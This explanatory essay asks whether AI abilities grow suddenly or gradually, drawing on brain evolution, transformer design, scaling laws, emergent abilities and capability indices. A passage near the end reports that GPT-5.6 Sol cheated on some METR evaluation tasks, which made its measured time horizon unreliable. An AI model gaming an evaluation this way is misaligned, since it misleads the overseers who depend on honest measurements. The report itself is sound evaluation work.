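Ngo also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. An idea that arrives late may also have a larger effect, because more computing power is available by then.

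Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded in the comments that Ngo was treating a difference in aims as a lack of skill. He imagined a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because he already knows a lot of mathematics. His ability in algebra jumps, but only because he had not been trying to learn it before. Shah expects gradual progress from developers even if they are no cleverer than evolution, as long as they keep selecting for usefulness.

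Shah's version is stronger, because it means we can infer little from the human example about any quality that people measure and pay for. Abilities that developers want but have no good way to measure could still appear suddenly if developers train on easier tasks and hope that the abilities generalise, as Ngo thinks they might.

### What fits in a genome

Defenders of a simple learning algorithm often point out how little information people inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to record, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The genome is by far the largest store of inherited information in a fertilised egg.

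The human cortex has something like 100 trillion synapses. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the size of the genome. Specifying which of 16 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 34 bits per synapse, or hundreds of terabytes in all. Genes therefore cannot store an adult's knowledge of a language or a city as a list of connections. Most of that detail has to come from learning, or from growth processes that leave it partly to chance.

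Genes can still specify a lot of structure when it follows a rule. A short instruction such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" determines billions of synapses. A crude template for a face, a rough map of the body and a taste for sugar would also take little space in the genome.

The argument is even weaker evidence that the brain has only one algorithm. If describing one mechanism takes 100 kilobytes, or about fifty pages of text, describing thirty would take 3 megabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the genome. Even if only a tenth of the genome is useful, there is room for hundreds of mechanisms, although the same genes also build the rest of the body.

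The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is also not small enough to show that the change was simple. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Recording each difference takes roughly 10 bits, mostly to give its distance from the previous one, so the full list takes about 40 megabytes. Most of these differences probably do nothing, and the list leaves out inserted and duplicated stretches of DNA, but it could still encode several new mechanisms as well as a larger cortex. A better argument for a simple change is that six million years is a short time for evolution to assemble many complicated new parts that work together.

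### Learning under innate guidance

Byrnes and Marblestone both describe powerful general learning in the brain as depending on a good deal of innate machinery. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and what he calls the steering subsystem. The learning part, which includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (part of the basal ganglia), starts life with almost no useful content. The steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for hunger, pain, fear, social drives and much else. These circuits send rewards and other training signals to the learning part.

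The genome argument creates a puzzle for this account. Genes can't build a circuit that rewards the sight of a birthday cake, as they can for the taste of sugar, because the neurons that come to represent cakes depend on what a child has seen. Byrnes proposes that simple innate reactions become attached to learned ideas through learning circuits, some of which are trained to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A child sees a cake, eats it, and the brainstem reacts to the sugar. After a few repetitions, the sight of a cake alone produces the prediction, and the steering subsystem can respond to that.

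Newborns show some of these innate reactions. Within hours of birth, babies follow a face-like pattern with their eyes more than a scrambled one. They relax at a sweet taste and grimace at a bitter one, and so do babies born without most of the cortex, which suggests that the brainstem is enough to produce these reactions to taste. Byrnes thinks that early attention to faces gives the cortex plenty of examples for learning to recognize people. Wobber and colleagues note that face recognition emerges similarly early in human and chimpanzee infants, and that abilities from the first few months are much more alike in the two species than later ones. If steering explains the human advantage, the relevant differences must therefore be subtle at birth or take effect later.

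One candidate is the striatum, which helps the brain learn from reward. Scientific American reports that human evolution appears to have reshaped it in a way that probably increases attention to social signals and makes language easier to learn. A child who finds speech more rewarding will listen more and learn more from adults, so a modest change outside the cortex could have started the growth of culture. The evidence for this sequence is indirect. If it is right, a better training signal could give an AI system new abilities without any change to its design, and a team could introduce that signal in one step.

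The cerebellum gives a clearer case of learning outside the cortex. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, a rabbit learns to blink at the tone. One set of fibres carries a signal for the tone to the cerebellum, and another, from the brainstem, carries a signal for the puff. The puff signal changes the synapses that were active shortly before it, until the tone alone triggers a well-timed blink. Rabbits can learn this after surgeons remove the cortex, but not after damage to one small region of the cerebellum. This is the arrangement Byrnes describes, in which an innate circuit supplies a teaching signal and a learning circuit learns to anticipate it.

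The cerebellum also complicates the argument from cortical size. Across mammals, it has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, and Herculano-Houzel found that the two numbers increase together. Human evolution therefore added more neurons to the cerebellum than to the cortex. It is unclear whether the cerebellum grew even faster in apes and humans than this pattern predicts. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* found no statistical evidence that apes have relatively large cerebella, but cites other work that found faster growth.

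### Does the cortex do it alone?

In Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, Marblestone distinguishes three ways the cortex might be uniform. All its areas might perform the same computation from moment to moment. They might share only a learning rule, which could produce different computations in different places. Or they might share only a way of communicating, while their circuits and learning rules differ. He considers the first least plausible and the last most plausible.

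He also outlined the idea that the brain has many objectives, and suggested that one generic and powerful learning mechanism could serve them all. Marblestone added that structures outside the cortex matter too, including the hippocampus, which seems to be involved in memory and navigation. He thought the brain might rely on a "small" number of algorithms, by which he meant possibly 20 or 30.

On both men's accounts, the cortex does not produce broad capability alone. It may hold most of what an adult knows about chess, cooking and physics, and it may have acquired that knowledge through a single learning rule. But other brain structures determine what it attends to and which outcomes are rewarded, and they do some of the learning. The children and apes in Herrmann's study may have differed mainly in what they found worth watching.

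For an engineer, the important question is how much of this guidance serves competence and how much serves human life in particular. An AI system doesn't need hunger or a fear of heights. Byrnes thinks the social instincts, which make up much of the steering subsystem's complexity, are also unnecessary for general intelligence, though he would like to understand them to make AI safe. If he is right, the cortex's learning algorithm plus a few simple rewards might be enough, and discovering that algorithm could matter a great deal. But if children need dozens of well-timed drives to learn language and reasoning, whoever discovered the algorithm would still have to find substitutes for those drives, and the gains would probably arrive over many steps.

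## The transformer: one architecture for text, images, code and proteins

Engineers' own candidate for a general learning design is the transformer, which they have trained on text, images, computer code and proteins. Unlike the cortex, it is fully specified, so researchers can change one part at a time and measure the effect. They can also ask how much of a system's breadth comes from the design and how much from what developers add.

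### Attention and prediction

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, the small units that software divides the input into. In text, a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The network turns each token into a vector and adds information about its position in the sequence. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The blocks have the same structure but different weights.

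Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the network calculates three more, known as the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what the position has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The network compares a query with each key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so a good match gets a high score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula

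Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values for all positions. Each key has d_k entries, and dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores from becoming too large. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

In the sentence "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry", the scaled scores for "it" might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "because", if we ignore the other words. Softmax turns these into weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so "it" receives information mostly from "dog". Each attention layer does this several times in parallel with different learned parameters, so it can follow different kinds of relation at once. In most language models a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the network could copy the word it is supposed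 to predict.

The feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both layers add their results to the vector they received instead of overwriting it. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, these additions replace the gates that older networks used to keep the training signal from fading.

After the last block, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that follows had probability p, the error is −ln p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. It has no separate goal for grammar or arithmetic, but learning either one helps the network predict some tokens.

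Marcus and colleagues proposed ten computations for the cortex, including routing, which sends signals to different places as needed. Attention routes every kind of content with a single operation. Its success shows that one general mechanism can handle routing, but because people designed that mechanism, it doesn't show that a network would discover it unaided.

### Turning data into tokens

Attention works the same way whatever the tokens stand for. To use a transformer on a new kind of data, engineers mainly need a way to cut the data into pieces and turn each piece into a vector.

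| Data | A typical token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code | A word, symbol or fragment | "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful" |
| Images | A small square patch | A picture 224 pixels square gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels |
| Sound | A short slice of a chart of frequencies | Thirty seconds gives 1,500 slices in the speech network described earlier |
| Proteins | One amino acid, the building block of proteins | Human insulin gives 51 tokens |

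One network can take several kinds of data at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer transformer from the Chinese company DeepSeek that takes in images and text and produces text. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a model that represents protein sequences and ordinary language with one shared set of tokens, so it can answer questions about proteins and design new ones.

These systems still have some parts designed for particular kinds of data. Images need a different front end from text, and DeepSeek's engineers balance the network's workload separately for image and text tokens. AMix-2 generates a block of tokens at a time and refines it over several passes, rather than simply predicting the next token. "One architecture for everything" is therefore a slight exaggeration, though these additions are small compared with the rest of the network.

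### What more scale buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training computation. It led developers to spend extra computation mainly on larger networks. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers and concluded that size and data should grow at equal rates. They followed this advice in building a model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

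L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where

- L is the average error per token;
- N is the number of weights in the network;
- D is the number of tokens it trains on;
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly;
- A and a set how much error comes from limited size and how fast it falls;
- B and b do the same for limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph and fitted the formula again. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, and its developers used about 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion in all. With the refitted constants, its predicted error is

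L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent would have an error of 1.97. Doubling both the network and the data takes about four times the computation and lowers the error to 1.94. Only the last two terms can shrink, and halving them would take seven times the weights and seven times the data, or about 49 times the computation.

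The formula therefore predicts that average error will fall steadily as the resources required rise steeply, but not which abilities a model will have. Average error could barely change while a model became much better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct. This is one reason people disagree about whether abilities arrive suddenly.

Later researchers have corrected both laws. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that Kaplan's team misjudged how error falls with scale, partly because they used small models and left some weights out of the count. A software problem stopped the Hoffmann team's curve fitting too early. The resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted both the team's other results and the way they trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues refit the curve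 and restored the figure of about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this figure holds under three ways of counting Chinchilla's weights.

Researchers have also questioned the form of the law, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the 2022 fitting method as still widely used. The formula treats size and data as separate sources of error. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. They raised the sum of the last two terms to a power k, which restores the link between size and data in Kaplan's version. On their own training runs, this cut the average mistake in predicting the largest models from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent. On another team's runs, the mistake fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent. At large enough scales, the two formulas' estimates of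 the best number of tokens per weight differ a hundredfold, so even people who trust scaling laws have reason to be careful about extending them far beyond the data.

Similar laws hold outside language. OpenAI researchers built GPT-4b micro from a small version of GPT-4o, trained it mostly on proteins, and found that larger networks and datasets brought predictable gains. They cautioned that computer-based tests of protein models are often poor predictors of usefulness in a laboratory.

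### How broad the models of late 2026 are

Protein design is a good test of breadth because biologists already have strong specialised models for comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design protein shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The researchers also had some of the designs made and tested.

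In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to make, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 bound their target. All five targets had at least one successful design, but 18 of the 35 were for one target and another had only one.

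In the second experiment, the models redesigned sequences for existing proteins. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 128 bound the target. The success rate was much higher, but the problem was also easier because the designs started from antibodies that already worked.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer-based tests. The first three rows below come from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results.

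| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing small binding proteins, tested in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion, in an earlier experiment) |

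The score of 43.7 per cent came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the shapes in that test. The models may also have memorised published proteins that informed some of their answers. The laboratory comparison is rough because the two experiments were separate. Still, a model not built for biology came close to the specialists on several tasks and beat them on others. It remained weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, which specialised models do well.

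Some of the competition between general and specialised models is between similar architectures trained on different data. Protein language models, for example, are usually transformers trained on amino acids instead of words. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes a recent release that pairs such a model with a separate one for predicting structures. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* instead joins a specialised protein model to the general language model Qwen3, which explains step by step what a protein probably does. There would be little reason to build such a system if general training had made specialised training useless.

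General models also do well in mathematics and computer security. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra set records on a range of mathematics and science tests and can work directly in scientific software. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from its predecessor's 78.5. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each board game, so this breadth in one model is a real change. However, these fields are alike in that people have written a great deal about them and a computer can check much of the work.

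Robotics lacks both advantages. Engineers can represent a robot's movements as tokens, as Google DeepMind did in 2023 with RT-2, a network trained on images and text from the web and then trained further to produce commands for a robot arm. The robot could handle kinds of objects that were missing from its own training data, but it learned no new physical movements from the web data. Recordings of robot movement are much scarcer than text, and this scarcity, rather than the architecture, may explain some of the lag.

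### What developers add

A transformer trained only to predict text will follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers turn it into a useful assistant with several additions.

Training a model with human feedback usually begins with people comparing pairs of its answers. A second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the model. In subjects where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct answers without human judges.

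One common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each result with the average. Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a correct attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The method only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, so it depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

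Such rewards also encourage long chains of reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, so the text serves as working memory and the model can use more computation on harder problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion weights. With more time to reason, the smaller model reached comparable results on reasoning tasks but stayed behind on knowledge. Longer reasoning can make up for a smaller network on problems that can be worked out, but not on questions that depend on facts the network never stored.

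Tools such as search engines and programs let a model look things up and calculate exactly. The protein designs depended on the models writing and running code to explore possible shapes. Developers can also run many copies of a model as a team of agents, with some planning, some doing the work and some checking it.

Whether a transformer produced an ability "alone" depends on which of the three meanings discussed earlier a person has in mind.

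| Addition | Task-specific parts? | Goals or rewards? | Human data or tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Yes, the checkers | Yes | Yes, the problems |
| Tools | Yes, outside the network | No | Yes |
| Long chains of reasoning | No | Usually, to train them | Little beyond pretraining |
| Teams of agents | Sometimes, as assigned roles | No | Yes, software and instructions |

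Pretraining rules out the most demanding meaning even before these additions. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens of text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The weakest meaning, "without task-specific parts", is easier to defend, because none of the additions requires a new kind of transformer block. Most of the specialisation is in the checkers and tools around the network. In Byrnes's account of the brain, innate circuits outside the cortex similarly supply the rewards that guide it.

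DeepSeek's training method also makes it harder to distinguish one general system from a collection of parts. Its engineers first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own data and rewards. They then trained a single model to imitate all of them. This model writes its own answers and learns to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. The finished system is one network, but people decided which skills it needed and trained each one separately. A defender of the many-parts view could reasonably say that the parts have moved from the architecture into the training.

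### Transformers against recurrent networks

If scale and training account for most of the progress, another architecture might have done just as well. The obvious alternative is the recurrent network, the standard design for language before 2017. It reads tokens one at a time and updates a summary of fixed size, so any information used later has to fit into that summary. The best-known type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), uses learned gates to control what the summary keeps.

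Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same error. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much as transformers to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017, and they project that it keeps growing at larger scales.

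They also built a transformer without four later improvements, such as newer ways of representing a token's position. It was somewhat less efficient than a modern transformer, by about the same amount at every scale. Changes to the transformer since 2017 seem to have brought modest, fixed efficiency gains, whereas the gain from moving away from LSTMs grows with computation.

At the training budgets of 2023, the improvements studied give a projected 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM. That gain is the product of 352-fold from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. If these figures are right, architecture has mattered a great deal, mostly because of the transformer.

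The projection, however, extends from a transformer with 29 million weights, the largest in these experiments, to DeepSeek's larger V4 model, which has about 55,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in the measured trends would change the final number considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their conclusion that the advantage grows with scale is more secure than the figure of 352.

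In the data Gundlach and colleagues use, the computation behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold saving equals roughly three years of growth. AI Impacts would not count that as a substantial jump even if the transformer had brought the whole gain at once.

But a better architecture might be hard to recognise early. If its advantage appears only at large scale, it could look ordinary or even worse than existing designs in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some useful algorithms may have been missed for this reason. Researchers who took such a design straight from small tests to a very large training run could be surprised, while those who scaled it up in stages would probably see the advantage grow.

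### What open-weight models changed in 2026

Companies that release their models' weights usually publish the designs too, and the 2026 designs are less uniform than the original transformer. Many use a mixture of experts, in which each block has a large set of alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, which lets it store much more information without a matching increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that this design cuts training computation by about half. The experts all have the same form and become different during training, so the architecture is still fairly uniform.

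Attention has changed more. The original form compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention that need less computation. One groups neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and selects the most relevant of them, while the other compresses the text more heavily and uses every entry. For texts of a million tokens, the larger model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that its predecessor did, and a tenth of the memory for keys and values. By the test applied earlier to cortical areas, the two kinds of layer differ in more than their settings, because the degree of compression is only a setting but the selection is an extra step.

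Other developers have brought back recurrent networks in hybrids that replace most attention layers with "linear" layers, which, like an LSTM, keep a summary of fixed size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that such a model learned more efficiently in pretraining than Olmo 3, a comparable transformer. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a larger hybrid, with 31.6 billion weights, in which the researchers changed only the type of recurrent layer.

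The teams behind Kimi, Olmo and Qwen independently chose three linear layers for every attention layer, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). In the Kimi team's tests, this ratio gave a perplexity of 5.65 (lower perplexity means less prediction error).

| Linear layers per attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The whole range is only about 2 per cent wide. With seven linear layers to each attention layer, the model also became worse at finding specific information in a long text, which a fixed-size summary can easily lose. Removing the linear layers from a trained hybrid raised its perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. This mainly shows how much the trained network had come to depend on its linear layers. It does not prove that they matter most, because a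 network trained with attention alone does almost as well.

These results suggest that broad capability doesn't depend on the exact transformer design of 2017. Developers can replace most of its attention layers without reducing average performance, as long as some part of the network can still look up earlier details precisely. Pure LSTMs lack that ability, and they fall further behind as computation grows.

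It is uncertain how far this applies to the strongest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their full designs. GPT-6 is presumably a descendant of the transformer, since the T in GPT stands for "transformer", but outsiders can't tell how many kinds of layer it contains or how much of its skill with proteins came from changes to those layers.

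## Whether language models gained abilities suddenly or gradually

Between 2020 and 2024, developers made language models much larger while keeping the basic transformer design, so these models show fairly directly how one architecture behaves as it grows. Their average prediction error fell smoothly, as the scaling laws describe, but some abilities seemed to appear suddenly.

### The thresholds of 2022

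*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of "emergent" abilities, meaning those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. In a typical test, a model received a few solved problems and then a new one of the same kind, with no further training. Models below a certain size did about as well as random guessing, while the next larger model did much better.

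| Task | Model | Weights at which the ability appeared | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
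| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The number of weights needed for an ability varies between models. LaMDA scored close to zero on arithmetic until it had 68 billion weights, five times as many as GPT-3 needed. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's weights and a similar amount of computation.

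Developers also trained only a few sizes of each model, with wide gaps between them. The next size of PaLM after 62 billion weights was 540 billion, which took almost nine times the computation to train. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, training computation takes about a year and a half to increase that much. An ability could have improved steadily between those two sizes without anyone training a model that showed the intermediate stages.

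When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test with the ordinary one-directional design and more computation. In this case, greater scale was enough to fix what had looked like a fault in the architecture.

### All-or-nothing scoring

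In May 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps were illusions. *Emergence* (2025) reproduces a passage in which they attribute the jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric" rather than to any fundamental change in the models.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

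| Chance of getting each step right | Success on ten steps | Success on a hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model whose chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 95 per cent goes from completing 11 per cent of ten-step tasks to completing 60 per cent. If each step were scored separately, the score would rise only from 80 to 95 per cent. Adding long numbers is similar, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy can jump while the probability a model assigns to each correct token improves smoothly.

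Wei and colleagues had already found some evidence for this. On six of their tasks, models became steadily better at predicting the right answer even at sizes where their official scores were still close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the tasks only required choosing among a few options, with no series of steps that all had to be right.

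The objection is also narrower than the word "illusion" suggests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and his co-authors were arguing about prediction, and did not call all-or-nothing measures wrong or smooth ones better. If people call an ability emergent because nobody could have predicted it, the label doesn't fit when a smoother measure would have let them predict it.

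All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice in practice. One false step invalidates a proof, and an attack on a computer network may fail if any stage fails. Gradual improvement in a model can therefore affect people suddenly. A company that pays for finished work might see a model go from useless to valuable within a year, although its skill at each step improved only slightly.

Such a threshold is less sharp when results are easy to check. If a model succeeds on about 11 per cent of its attempts and a computer can check the results, ten independent attempts give about a 68 per cent chance of at least one success. A model can therefore be useful in software and formal mathematics long before it is reliable. The threshold stays sharp in surgery or diplomacy, because people can't try ten times and keep the best result.

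### Abilities that appear late under smooth measures

The choice of scoring method does not explain every apparent jump in ability. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at several points during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Besides accuracy, they used two smooth measures, the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three stayed flat until the model's pretraining prediction error fell below a certain level, then improved.

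A model that cannot yet connect a question with its four options gives each one about the same probability, so even a smooth measure stays near 25 per cent. Partial progress, such as learning more of the relevant facts, does not raise the score until the model can use it to choose an answer.

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by prediction error instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models have it only once their error falls below a certain level. This helps with forecasting, because scaling laws predict error fairly well. But researchers can only find that level for a task by testing models that have already fallen below it, so the method offers little warning about tasks that no model can yet do.

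An ability can improve sharply when plotted against error and still take years to develop. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the error from 1.97 to 1.87 takes roughly 300 times the computation, or about four years of growth at the rate given above. The ability will seem less sudden to the public if it improves over a wider range of error.

Chance can also make improvement look more sudden than it is. Before training begins, a random seed sets the network's initial weights and often the order of its data. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers work in which training runs that differed only in their seeds scored either low or high, with few in between. Suppose 20 per cent of runs at one size learn a skill and score 90, while the rest score 10. At a larger size, 70 per cent learn it. The average rises from 26 to 66, but someone who trains one model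 of each size will probably see a jump from 10 to 90.

In that example, each network either learns the skill or doesn't, and the odds of learning it change gradually with scale. Companies seldom train their largest models more than once, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a striking result came from crossing a threshold or from a lucky training run.

### A combined index

Single tests are a poor guide to broad capability in any case, because a model can go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores in a year or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each test it fits an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

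expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is how steeply scores rise. If D is 140 and a is 0.2, models rated 130, 140 and 150 should score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. The index can therefore rise steadily while scores on one test shoot up. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

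The scores are estimates, often with a margin of several points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer statistical method that gives better-justified margins. A single number can also only roughly summarise a model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, but it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

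Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of record-setting models that answer directly and another to the scores of those that reason at length before answering. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14. The second line reaches 166 in late September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra seems to be close to the trend.

None of the record-setting models since September 2024 was far above the line either. OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, was the furthest above it, by about 1.7 points, or roughly six weeks of progress at the new rate. GPT-4, in March 2023, was about 3 points above the older line, or half a year of progress at the slower rate of the time. It kept first place for almost a year, the longest lead Epoch AI has recorded, although its score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

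### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours of human work. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and record how long each task takes. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

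where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, which is usually much less. Nor does it cover every kind of work, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

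Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of about 17.4 hours. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the horizon was only 3.1 hours. Setting b to 0.8 reproduces both figures and predicts 91 per cent success on one-hour tasks. A model like this can be very useful for short tasks but still too unreliable to do a day's work unsupervised.

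The growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates amount to 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year, though the last is based on few models.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of tasks AI can do is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace, going from 17.4 hours to 40 takes 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. The comparison is rough because the task suites differ, but reaching a working week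 by late 2026 does not depart much from the trend.

Long horizons are hard to measure, however, and a change in scoring can look like a jump. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. The gap between the lowest and highest equals about 1.6 years of progress if horizons double every 129 days, Metavert's figure for the trend since 2023.

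The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model through that range quickly, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

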